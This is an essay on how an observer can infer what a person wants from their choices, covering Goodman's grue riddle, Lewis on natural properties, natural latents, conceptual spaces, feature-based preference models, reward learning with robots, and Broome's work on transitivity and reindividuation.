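Knowing what Karl believes is not enough to determine what he wants, because an interpreter can still shift value between green and blue emeralds and fit the same choices. Lewis concluded that an interpreter needs a constraint on desires too. In his example, the interpreter should presume that someone wants a long life, rather than a long life if they were not born on a Monday and a life of an even number of weeks if they were.

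Eligibility excludes strange desires of this kind, but we can't use it to determine whether Karl prefers green emeralds or blue ones. An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) shows the same limit. If someone wants a saucer of mud and can't say what would be good about having one, we don't understand them. An interpreter could explain any purchase of fruit by saying that the buyer has a basic desire for a saucer of mud and believes that buying fruit will lead to one. Naturalness doesn't exclude this interpretation, because mud is not a gerrymandered property and is probably easier to define from physics than a home is. The interpretation seems wrong because nobody has a reason to want mud for its own sake, so an interpreter needs some standard of reasonable desire besides naturalness.

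Lewis's proposal is also about what makes an interpretation correct, given everything the person would do. If the buyer in the fruit shop would take the unsweet import, "wants s" fits badly, however eligible it is. But the observer has seen only ten purchases of local fruit, and to predict the choice from those, the observer has to assume that people's choices usually follow natural properties.

### Meaning, induction and physics

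Many philosophers have read Lewis as proposing that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. They call the tendency of words to refer to such properties *reference magnetism*. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains it with a tie between two interpretations of a language, which differ only over what one word refers to and explain its use equally well. If the word still refers to the first candidate, and the same happens in all similar ties, the first candidate is reference-magnetic.

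Before the twentieth century, for example, physicists used the word "mass" in a way that fitted rest mass and the sum of mass and kinetic energy equally well. Physicists now find rest mass more interesting because it does not depend on the observer's frame of reference, and we take Newton to have meant rest mass.

In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson denies that Lewis thought naturalness directly affects what words mean. On Weatherson's reading, naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, and a good interpretation represents people as reasonable. Their beliefs and desires then determine the conventions of their language, which determine what their words mean. Lewis did start with words when replying to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, but he explained that he was only accepting Putnam's terms of debate and that it would be better to start with attitudes.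 This reading suits the study of preferences better, since a buyer can want sweet fruit without having a word for it.

Weatherson then argues that the properties we can reasonably project are often not the ones that physics picks out. People readily project colours, which have no central place in the laws of nature. Being an electron does, but someone who didn't know this could not reasonably infer the mass of all electrons from the mass of one. Weatherson also compares being in a world where all emeralds are green with being in a world where all emeralds are grue. Neither property marks a real similarity between things, because everything in such a world has it. Yet we need much less evidence to believe that we are in the first kind of world.

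If Weatherson is right, the emerald case depends on facts about what it is reasonable to believe, and these facts do not come from physics. Lewis could accept this, since Weatherson reports that Lewis thought some facts about rationality were basic. But it weakens the argument for a privileged feature basis, because calling green more natural than grue, in the sense that matters here, would then mean that we may project green and not grue. Goodman wanted an explanation of why we may do that.

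Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, list eleven roles that Lewis gave to natural properties. They take no side on whether a single ranking of properties could play all eleven, but they give reasons someone might doubt it. One reason concerns mass. Lewis held that two things are exact duplicates if they and their parts match in all perfectly natural properties. Things that differ in mass are not duplicates, so exact masses such as 4.183748 grams seem to be perfectly natural. But two things can differ slightly in mass and still be extremely similar, and it is very hard to refer to exactly one of these masses. Laws about mass would also become endless lists if physicists had to state them separately for each value.

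Another of their examples, moral permissibility, bears more directly on what people want. Some moral realists think permissibility is very easy to refer to, because any community that uses a word to guide conduct in a certain way will refer to it. But it has no obvious short definition in terms of physics. An interpreter will therefore find permissibility a natural thing for someone to care about if it judges naturalness by ease of reference, but not if it judges by length of definition.

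Dorr and Hawthorne think Weatherson's way of connecting naturalness with induction is too simple, and suggest applying naturalness to whole assignments of probability. The most natural assignment is not always a good starting point. One that treats all coin tosses as fair and independent is quite natural, but it makes learning impossible, as the uniform prior does in the oatmeal example. So they propose averaging many assignments, with more weight on the more natural ones. This would give the observer in the fruit shop a prior that did not depend on a choice of vocabulary, provided there is a fact about which assignments are more natural.

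### The length of ordinary concepts

Most of what people want, such as to go home or to have their friends keep promises, is hard to define in physical terms. Williams writes that he has no idea how to define even "shoes and string and sealing wax" in terms of microphysics. A home can be a house, a boat or a tent, and whether it is someone's home depends on their habits, their memories and perhaps the law. Any physical definition would be very long, with a separate clause for each kind of case, so an interpreter who prefers short definitions may ascribe the wrong desire.

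Suppose someone returns to the same warm flat every evening. They may want to be at home, or they may want to be in an enclosed space at about 20 °C. Lewis didn't say exactly how to trade eligibility against fit, but suppose the desire to be at home takes 1,000 bits to define, the desire for a warm enclosed space takes 200, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. The desire for a warm enclosed space then starts out 2<sup>800</sup> times as probable. If the person sometimes walks past a warm hotel to reach a cold flat, and each such choice shifts the odds by a factor of nine, an observer would need to see 253 of them before the desire to be at home became more probable. That will never happen if the flat is always warm and the person never passes anywhere else to stay.

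The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Theodore Sider's worry that green and grue may have only infinitely long definitions in terms of the perfectly natural properties. If so, the two would count as equally natural, and length of definition could not explain even the standard example of one property being more natural than another.

Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, considers a partial defence. Two biological theories both need long definitions to connect them with physics, but if these are about equally long, their length doesn't affect the comparison between the theories. The same applies to desires. "Wants to be at home" and "wants to be at home until day 21, and in a hotel afterwards" both require a definition of home, so the second is longer whatever that definition is. This excludes gerrymandered versions of an ordinary desire, at least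 if the definitions are finite, but not the desire for a warm enclosed space, which needs no definition of home.

One could also measure length from properties outside physics. Williams considers the view, which he associates with Jonathan Schaffer, that perfectly natural properties occur wherever there are laws, causes and real similarities, including in biology and geology. This would help with hunger, illness and sweetness. Biologists can describe, for example, how sugars affect taste receptors and why animals seek them. But Williams does not see how to get from the special sciences to artefacts, or to concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as cruelty. If psychology counts as one of these sciences, belief and desire may be perfectly natural, and then Lewis could no longer explain them in terms of something more basic.

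Another option is to leave naturalness undefined and treat it as a basic fact that some properties are more natural than others. But an interpretation ascribes many contents at once, and comparisons between single properties may not yield a ranking of whole interpretations. Williams gives an example with three interpretations of the words "rock", "tree" and "human". The first assigns more natural properties than the second to "rock" and "human", the second does better than the third on "rock" and "tree", and the third does better than the first on "tree" and "human". Each interpretation beats one rival and loses to the other, so none ranks highest. If we knew *how much* more natural one property is than another, we could add up the differences, but we would have to treat these amounts as basic facts too.

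The easiest way to make "home" short is to measure from the interpreter's own language. Williams tests this proposal on English and finds several problems. If French speakers used "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than green, an English interpreter would wrongly conclude that they meant green. Creatures in a very different environment could presumably think about things for which English has no words. It is also hard to see why English should be the standard for everyone. In the fruit shop, an observer who has words for s and i and one who has words for t and i would each be right by their own standard, so under this proposal the world does not mark out the right properties.

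The choice of standard may sometimes be a harmless convention. Williams, following Hartry Field, compares it with the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Two standards can assign different things to single words and still agree on when every whole sentence is true. If only whole sentences matter for explaining what people do, the choice between two such standards is unimportant. But some standards change what whole sentences mean. For example, wanting there to be no suffering is different from wanting no suffering in a particular region. The choice between s and t is not a convention either, because the two desires lead to different purchases.

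### Natural latents

The most developed attempt to find higher-level patterns without definitions from physics is statistical. A *latent variable* is a quantity that someone uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take two sets of observations, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and call a latent variable Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions:

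- *Mediation:* X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given Λ, so P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* either set of observations is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) for some functions f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Two well-separated regions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either. Once we know it, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about those in the other.

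In practice, the conditions usually hold only approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the batches are independent. Either batch gives an estimate of the bias that is accurate to within about 0.03, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell measure this kind of approximation for a simpler quantity, the median of the first batch, which shows whether most of the tosses came up heads. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median, compared with one bit for a single fair toss. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is close to 1/2.

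Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to show when two people with different concepts can translate between them. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it can be determined from either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> alone, and Bob's variable must account for everything they share, so it determines hers. Conversely, if hers is a function of any variable Bob might use, it must be a function of X<sub>1</sub>, because X<sub>1</sub> trivially satisfies mediation and Bob could use it. The same argument applies to X<sub>2</sub>, so hers is natural. If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other. Approximate versions hold when the conditions are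 nearly met.

This helps with the objection about length, because a property can satisfy both conditions however long its physical definition is. Someone's post, their keys and the place where their dog waits in the evening all point to the same flat, and may be roughly independent once we know which flat it is. A promise leaves traces in the memories of two people and in what each of them does later. Homes and promises may therefore be approximately natural latents, and a careful observer who had never heard of either would have a reason to look for them. (Whether separate learners do arrive at the same variables is an empirical question.)

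The result helps less in choosing between s and t. Suppose the observations are two slices of the same fruit. Each slice shows whether the fruit is sweet, and neither shows where it came from, so s can be a natural latent and t cannot. Now suppose the observations are two whole fruits from a crate, each with a label, and that fruits in a crate have only their sweetness and origin in common. Each fruit reveals both s and i, and the natural latent is the pair. The pair of t and i contains the same information, so it is natural too. Alice can translate between the two pairs, but Wentworth and Lorell's conditions give her no reason to think "wants s" simpler than "wants t". If the observations were outputs from two scanners that detect only t, then t would be natural and s would not.

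Whether a latent is natural therefore depends on the observations and on how people divide them. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about both and make the same predictions. The two observers of emeralds made the same predictions only for the days before day 21, so the theorem does not apply to the case that separates green from grue, in which a batch from before that day is paired with a batch from after it.

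Even where observers agree, they will find many natural latents that the person doesn't care about. The post and the keys also indicate which tax district someone lives in, but few people go home because of it. Dorr and Hawthorne describe a version of Lewis's theory that might help here. It requires the relation between people's inner states and their contents to be natural, but allows the contents to be quite unnatural. If some state in a person's brain reliably responded to their home and guided them back to it, an interpreter could say that the person wants to be at home, even if "home" has a long definition. By the same standard, someone whose brain responded to t in this way could want t, so the interpreter would have to find out how the chooser works inside.

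## The view that human psychology supplies the features

On the view that human psychology supplies the features, the right features for inferring what a person wants are the ones that person uses. An observer whose mind works in much the same way can discover them more easily. Other people can know these features because they use them too or can ask.

While predicting emeralds takes categories that match the stones, an observer predicting fruit purchases therefore needs the buyer's categories. If the buyer sorts fruit by sweetness, then s is the right feature for working out what the buyer wants, even if s is no more useful than t in physics.

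### Entrenchment and innate similarity

Goodman's answer to his riddle was that some predicates are *entrenched*, meaning that people have often used them, or other words for the same things, to make predictions. When two hypotheses fit all the evidence but disagree about new cases, Goodman rejects the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. People have made countless predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so we should expect new emeralds to be green. Goodman thought that a category is right because it is entrenched, not the other way round.

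This rule is hard to accept as advice about emeralds, because people who had always spoken of "grue" could follow it and expect blue ones. It is more convincing as advice about people. If the shoppers in a town have always described fruit as sweet or sour in their recipes and complaints, that is evidence of how they sort fruit. A visitor who grew up with a word for t would predict their purchases better by adopting their words.

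Habits of classification have to start somewhere, and Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected Goodman's puzzle with an "innate flair" for grouping things that belong together. In his example, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without some "prior spacing of qualities" no creature could form a habit, because every new stimulus would be equally like and unlike the old ones. Watanabe made the same point arithmetically with his ugly duckling theorem.

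Quine thought that natural selection had fitted this spacing to the world. He wrote that creatures that always make the wrong inductions have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". This cannot answer Goodman, because all natural selection so far happened before T and could not have favoured creatures that sort by green over creatures that sort by grue. Quine was not troubled by the charge of circularity, since he saw philosophy as part of science and felt free to use Darwin's theory. An interpreter of people can be even less worried, because our sense of similarity does not have to be right about the world to predict what other people want, as long as they share it.

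People may share more than one set of features. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) quotes Quine as saying that a person's sense of similarity changes and multiplies with age, and that science eventually develops standards based on theory. A botanist classes tomatoes as fruit at work and as vegetables in the kitchen, so an interpreter has to know which classification the botanist is using.

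### Conceptual spaces

Since 1990 the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has developed a geometrical version of this idea. In a *conceptual space*, each object is a point, and similar objects are close together. The axes are *quality dimensions* such as temperature, weight and hue. Dimensions that always occur together form a *domain*. Nobody can see a hue without also seeing some brightness and intensity, so these three form the domain of colour. Gärdenfors proposes that a natural property is a *convex* region of one domain. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies entirely within it. Green seems to be convex, since any shade between two shades of green is also green.

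Whether something is grue depends partly on when somebody first examines it, so grue is not a region of colour space, and drawing it requires another axis. On a square chart, let hue run from blue on the left to green on the right, and the day of first examination run upwards, with T halfway up. Green fills the right half. Grue fills two quarters that meet only at a corner: the bottom right, where stones are green and first examined before T, and the top left, where they are blue and first examined later.

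An example shows that grue is not convex. Suppose each hue has a score from 0 to 10, with blue below 5 and green above 5, and T is the start of day 21. An emerald with a hue of 9, first examined on day 20, is grue. So is one with a hue of 4, first examined on day 40. Halfway between them is an emerald with a hue of 6.5, first examined on day 30. It is not grue, because it is green and was first examined after T.

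The fruit example has the same structure. On a chart of sweetness against distance from the shop, s covers one half and t covers two opposite corners.

However, a speaker of "grue" can redraw the chart by replacing the hue score with one that is the same before T and equals 10 minus the original score from T onwards. On this chart, grue fills the right half and green occupies two opposite corners. Convexity therefore favours green only after something else has fixed the dimensions. The philosopher Mormann argues that in many cases convexity does not help separate natural predicates from unnatural ones.

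Gärdenfors's dimensions come from psychology. Researchers ask people how similar pairs of colours look, and use a statistical method called *multidimensional scaling* to place the colours as points whose distances match the answers as closely as possible. People do not see a green stone before T and a blue stone after T as alike, so the mirrored hue score would fit their answers badly. Human perception therefore excludes grue, and the geometry adds a precise description.

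Similarity judgements do not determine which way the axes should point, but this does not matter because turning or stretching a chart keeps straight lines straight and convex regions convex. A robot that learns weighted sums can therefore represent the same preferences using either sweetness and size or their sum and difference, a choice that the learner without labels could not make. The mirrored hue score is a more serious problem because it cuts the chart at T and flips one piece.

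Convex regions would also make concepts easy to learn. If people remember one typical example of each colour and assign every shade to the nearest example, the resulting regions are always convex, and a learner needs only a few examples to start. Some experiments suggest that people share a sense of how similar colours are to one another. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) showed people how somebody had named a few colours and asked them to name the rest. They used these answers to teach the next group, and repeated this for thirteen generations. The classifications quickly came to resemble those of actual languages.

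Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that the convexity requirement is problematic both in theory and within Gärdenfors's own account. Gärdenfors replies that he offers convexity as an empirical hypothesis, so a good counterexample would count against that hypothesis but not against conceptual spaces. Convexity is a test for features, and what people like need not pass it. Someone may enjoy hot tea and iced tea but not lukewarm tea. The temperatures this person likes do not form a convex region, even though temperature is an ordinary dimension.

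### How features generate preferences

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give a formal account of how someone's preferences depend on features. At any moment, some set M of properties motivates the person. Write M(x) for the properties in M that option x has. The person also has a *weighing relation*, ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. The person then likes x at least as much as y exactly when

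M(x) ≥ M(y).

The weighing relation stays the same, but M can change with the situation. Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes and a person who ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" only, then "sweet" only, and then neither.

| Cake | Both properties motivate | Only sweetness motivates | Only health motivates |
|---|---|---|---|
| sweet, healthy | first | joint first | joint first |
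| not sweet, healthy | second | joint last | joint first |
| sweet, unhealthy | third | joint first | joint last |
| not sweet, unhealthy | last | joint last | joint last |

When the person is offered only the two middle cakes, they take the healthy one if both sweetness and health motivate them and the sweet one if only sweetness does. They weigh sweetness and health in the same way throughout, but an observer who saw both choices might conclude that the person was inconsistent or had changed their mind about health.

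Selfishness can work like this too. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Dietrich and List imagine players who add up the payoffs that motivate them. A player motivated only by their own payoff will defect, but one motivated by both payoffs will cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 3 if the other defects.

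Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation lies behind all of someone's preferences if two conditions hold. First, the person is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a new property starts to motivate them, their preference between two options that both lack it does not change. The proof assumes that whenever two sets of properties can each motivate the person, the properties common to both can do so alone.

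Dietrich and List respond to the worry that an observer could explain any choice by saying that M changed. They argue that the model makes testable predictions given a hypothesis about M or the weighing relation. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, the person's ranking can have at most eight levels.

The model allows a test between s and t. Suppose a buyer normally ranks sweet local fruit first, then sweet imports, then unsweet local fruit, then unsweet imports. In a hurry, the buyer prefers sweet fruit to unsweet and is indifferent to its origin. If the possible motivating properties are s and i, a single weighing relation accounts for both rankings, because both properties motivate the buyer normally and only s does in a hurry. If they are t and i, no weighing relation works. The normal ranking has four levels, so it needs both properties. The hurried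 ranking groups the two sweet kinds together, but t alone would group sweet local fruit with unsweet imports, i alone would group fruit by origin, and both together would produce the normal ranking again.

Changes in what the buyer attends to provide real evidence about features from preferences alone. But an observer needs to see how the buyer treats imports in both moods and to distinguish indifference from a weak preference. The test also assumes a list of candidate properties. A property that agrees with s until day 21 would pass the test as well as s does.

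Schwarz compares the proposal with multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method in applied decision analysis that also assigns utilities to combinations of properties. Both require someone to supply the properties. Dietrich and List say that which properties motivate a person is "a psychological issue" that their formalism cannot settle.

### Wants that nobody has shown

Psychology may also help to predict wants that a person has never had occasion to show. In symbols, de Font-Reaulx's rule for the value of an outcome o is

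V(o) = r(o) + Σ<sub>i</sub> Impact(o, x<sub>i</sub>),

where r(o) is the intrinsic value of o and Impact(o, x<sub>i</sub>) is the difference in expected value that o makes through x<sub>i</sub>.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it 0, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated then has a value of −5 − (−20) = 15, even if she places no value on it for its own sake. An observer using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and so expect her to want the vaccine even if she knew she was immune, when its value by the formula would be 0. An observer using the formula can also work backwards from her getting the vaccine to her wanting to avoid flu, and then predict other precautions she might take.

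De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistics are enough for some predictions, such as which songs someone will like, because millions of other listeners provide precedents. He thinks statistics will fail for personal circumstances and for events without precedent. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he does not know, would not want the scorpion in the bedroom, so he must be relying on what he knows about people in general.

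The results still depend on the list of ends. If Miriam wanted to be healthy until day 21 and ill afterwards, a vaccine that took effect on day 22 would have negative value for her. We ignore this possibility because no human we know of wants this. The method also works better for some wants than for others. De Font-Reaulx lists burgers, fast cars and a goal for Liverpool among the things people value. Knowing that a person wants to be healthy and safe would let us predict their attitude to scorpions, but not which football team they support.

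### Experiments with human features

People sometimes act on a simpler picture of a situation than an observer assumes. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows about bike lanes may conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

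Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture a *construal*. Instead of assuming that the person knows the true effects of actions, they use a path ζ to infer the reward function R together with T̃, the effects that the person has in mind:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

The test used three small mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several square blocks. Some blocks had light blue notches that a walker could pass through. The simulated walkers preferred either pink or yellow, and either knew about the notches or treated every block as solid, which made four types. Each type walked through all three mazes.

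The hard case was the walker who preferred pink and didn't know about the notches. This walker went to the pink goal in the one maze where it could be reached without a notch, and to the yellow goal in the other two. A model that inferred only rewards concluded with confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The model that also inferred the construal got the right answer, because a walker who preferred yellow would have had no reason to go to pink even once.

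Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker had realised they could pass through notches. In the hard case, 70% identified the preferred goal correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's judgements about rewards correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and at 0.757 with the reward-only model's. These correlations cover only four types of walker, so the difference between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The hard case is better evidence because the two models gave opposite answers and most people agreed with the joint model.

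However, the instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, and that each walker would always choose their preferred goal if it seemed accessible. The joint model had the same information. Both only had to decide *whether* a walker used a particular feature, without having to discover *which* features walkers might use. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded list like theirs would clearly be insufficient. In a later position paper, *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

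People can also teach features directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Andreea Bobu and colleagues had a robot ask for help when a person's correction suggested that its features were incomplete. The person then provided *feature traces*, sequences of states along which the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach a robot to keep a mug away from a laptop, for example, someone can start with the mug above the laptop and guide the robot's arm outwards. Traces are efficient because every earlier state ranks above every later one, so a trace of 11 states supplies 55 ordered pairs.

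*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn each feature separately before learning how people combine them. Participants taught the robots good features and found the procedure intuitive. The robots needed fewer examples and generalised better than robots that learned the whole reward at once.

The method relies on people knowing which aspect of the task they are correcting, which seems reasonable for tasks like moving a mug away from a laptop. But a single trace fits several features. As the mug moves away, it may also get closer to the edge of the table. A good teacher starts more traces from other places so that only the intended feature decreases in every trace, which takes the human skill of knowing which other features to vary.

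Bobu and other colleagues later tried a method closer to Gärdenfors's. In *SIRL* (2023), they asked people which two of three robot movements were most alike, and used the answers to train a set of features before the robot learned any particular reward. Some engineers now get suggestions for features from language models, which learn from what people have written, so the suggested features are likely to be entrenched in something close to Goodman's sense.

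### The regress

All these methods rely on evidence about which features people use, and that evidence is more behaviour, such as ratings, words, or the path of a hand moving a mug. If ten purchases cannot show whether a buyer uses s or t, it is not obvious why ten ratings would. An observer seems to need features to interpret the ratings, more behaviour to find those features, and so on.

Ratings do have the practical advantage that they can cover options nobody can offer. An observer could ask the buyer which import is more like a sweet local fruit. Someone who sorts fruit by s and i should name the sweet import, while someone who sorts by t and i should name the unsweet one. An observer could likewise ask people to compare emigrating with experiences they have already had. But judgements of similarity depend on the context, and the features people use to compare things may not be the ones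 that motivate them. For example, a buyer may compare fruit by colour but choose it by taste. Also, someone whose sense of similarity was going to flip on day 21 would have given the same ratings until then as someone whose sense of similarity was not going to change.

Asking buyers what they want still leaves the observer to interpret their answer, such as "something sweet". Saul Kripke made this difficulty famous in 1982 with an example from arithmetic. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, everything they have said about "plus" also fits "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. They can't settle the matter by explaining what they mean, because the explanation uses other words that have equally strange interpretations.

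People can also be wrong about what motivates them. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. An observer who trusted their explanations would have predicted their choices badly. Verbal reports are useful evidence, but they therefore cannot stop the regress.

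The appeal to common biology is more promising, because someone who shares another person's features doesn't have to infer them. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed that we often predict other people by *simulation*, which means imagining being in their situation and seeing what we would decide. To guess whether a stranger wants a scorpion in the bedroom, I don't need a list of the features that matter to people, because my own reaction already depends on them, including any I couldn't name.

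Simulation also handles some cases that defeat a list of features. If human wants changed on day 21, an interpreter whose list came from past behaviour would be wrong from then on, but one who simulated the choice that day would have changed in the same way as everyone else and would still be right. The second interpreter only has to assume that people whose minds have worked alike will continue to do so. Goodman could invent a gerrymandered rival to this assumption too, so the riddle remains. But the assumption is an ordinary generalisation about human beings, like the assumption that their hearts will go on beating. I think this is the best available reply to the regress, and it removes any special difficulty about preferences for interpreters who are enough like the chooser.

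Simulation works best for wants that nearly everyone has, and less well for those that vary with upbringing, expertise or temperament. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that about 60% of other students would agree too, while those who refused put the figure at about a third. Both groups seem to have used themselves as a guide, and at least one was badly wrong. For wants that vary, an interpreter has to rely on ratings, reports and choices instead.

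Simulation can start with the wrong features when the chooser belongs to another species. A person who watched a cat eat might describe its food as sweet or not sweet, but cats cannot taste sugar. In 2005 Xia Li and colleagues traced this to a defective gene for part of the receptor that detects sweetness. Biologists can therefore discover which features another species can use, even when humans don't use the same ones. They rely on human standards for what counts as a similar gene or response, and these standards have worked well so far. It is harder to see what would replace genes and receptors for a chooser that shares no biology with us.

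A machine that interprets people's choices cannot rely on a shared biology, so people have to teach it the features they use, unless its training has already given it a similar way of sorting things.

Even complete knowledge of someone's features can leave open what they want. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine would motivate him once he was inside and reverse his preference. Both preferences come from his own features and weighing relation. An observer who knew his psychology perfectly could predict what he would choose inside or outside the bar, but would still have to decide which choice to count as what he really wants.

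## The view that value judgements have to be supplied

The man outside the bar prefers to stay sober, but he would prefer wine if he went in. Most people would say he really wants to stay sober, partly because they think it is better for him. Some philosophers believe that every inference from choices to preferences depends on value judgements like this one, even when the chooser has no inner conflict. They think nobody can work out what a person wants without first judging which differences between outcomes could matter.

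Their main opponents follow David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that it is not "contrary to reason" to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, John Broome (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference or combination of preferences can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations are irrational. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but does not prefer A to C, violates *transitivity*.

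The moderate view seems to let an observer infer a person's preferences without judging them, because the observer assumes only that the preferences are consistent, whatever they are about. Broome argues that this assumption has no content until someone has judged which distinctions matter.

### Maurice's holidays

Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees that choice as cultured. His preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

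Maurice can defend himself by describing the outcomes more finely, which philosophers call *reindividuation*. He can treat staying at home after turning down Rome as one outcome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering as another. His preferences then form a consistent ranking of four outcomes, with the first kind of staying at home at the top, followed by Rome, mountaineering and the second kind of staying at home.

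*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) applies the same method to Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb chooses Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. He doesn't base these choices on any information. He just hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice. Their choices have the same form, even though most people would think Maurice sensible and Herb confused.

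Reindividuation can remove any cycle. Suppose someone chooses once between each pair of options, and we count an option as a different outcome each time it is paired with a different alternative. Every outcome then occurs in exactly one choice, so we can rank every chosen outcome above every rejected one. With five options there are ten pairs and 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible patterns of choice. Only 120 of these are transitive, one for each order of the five options. Transitivity therefore excludes 904 patterns before we split the outcomes and none afterwards.

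Splitting the outcomes also affects prediction. An observer who has seen Maurice choose home over Rome, and Rome over mountaineering, can use transitivity to predict that he will choose home over mountaineering. If staying home may count as a different outcome depending on the alternative, the observer can't predict anything from those choices. Similarly, someone who counts ten purchases of sweet fruit as ten signs of one preference has assumed that the day of the week makes no difference. If sweet fruit on Monday and sweet fruit on Tuesday are different outcomes, Monday's purchase is no evidence about Tuesday's.

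We can't even tell from the cycle which outcome to split. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even better. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so we need two versions of Rome in her ranking. We can add a third person, Max, who enjoys the mountains unless he has given up Rome for them. All three make the same choice from each pair of holidays, but their choices differ when all three holidays are available.

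| Person | Ranking, best first | Choice from all three holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice | home instead of Rome; Rome; mountains; home instead of mountains | Rome |
| Mauricette | Rome instead of mountains; mountains; home; Rome instead of home | mountains |
| Max | mountains instead of home; home; Rome; mountains instead of Rome | home |

For example, if Maurice stays at home when all three holidays are available, he has turned down the mountains and feels like a coward. That rules out staying at home, and he prefers Rome to the mountains.

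### Broome's remedy

Broome suggests two ways to give transitivity content again. One is his *principle of individuation*, which lets us distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but accept *rational requirements of indifference*, which forbid a preference between outcomes that don't differ in this way.

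Herb ranks "Fiat instead of Renault" above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". If rationality requires him to be indifferent between the two Fiat outcomes, his preferences form a cycle again. Maurice can escape a cycle if cowardice makes staying at home worse. Broome calls such a difference a *justifier*, and according to Filipović he ties justifiers to whatever makes an outcome better or worse.

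A Humean can't accept either remedy, because each implies that some preferences are irrational on their own. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

What counts as a justifier is often unclear. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it after refusing to go and see some. If feeling silly is enough to make staying at home a different outcome, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen seems to be enough too, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. If it isn't enough, it is unclear why Maurice should ignore something that matters to him. To apply Broome's test, we need to know which feelings it is reasonable to act on, and people disagree about that.

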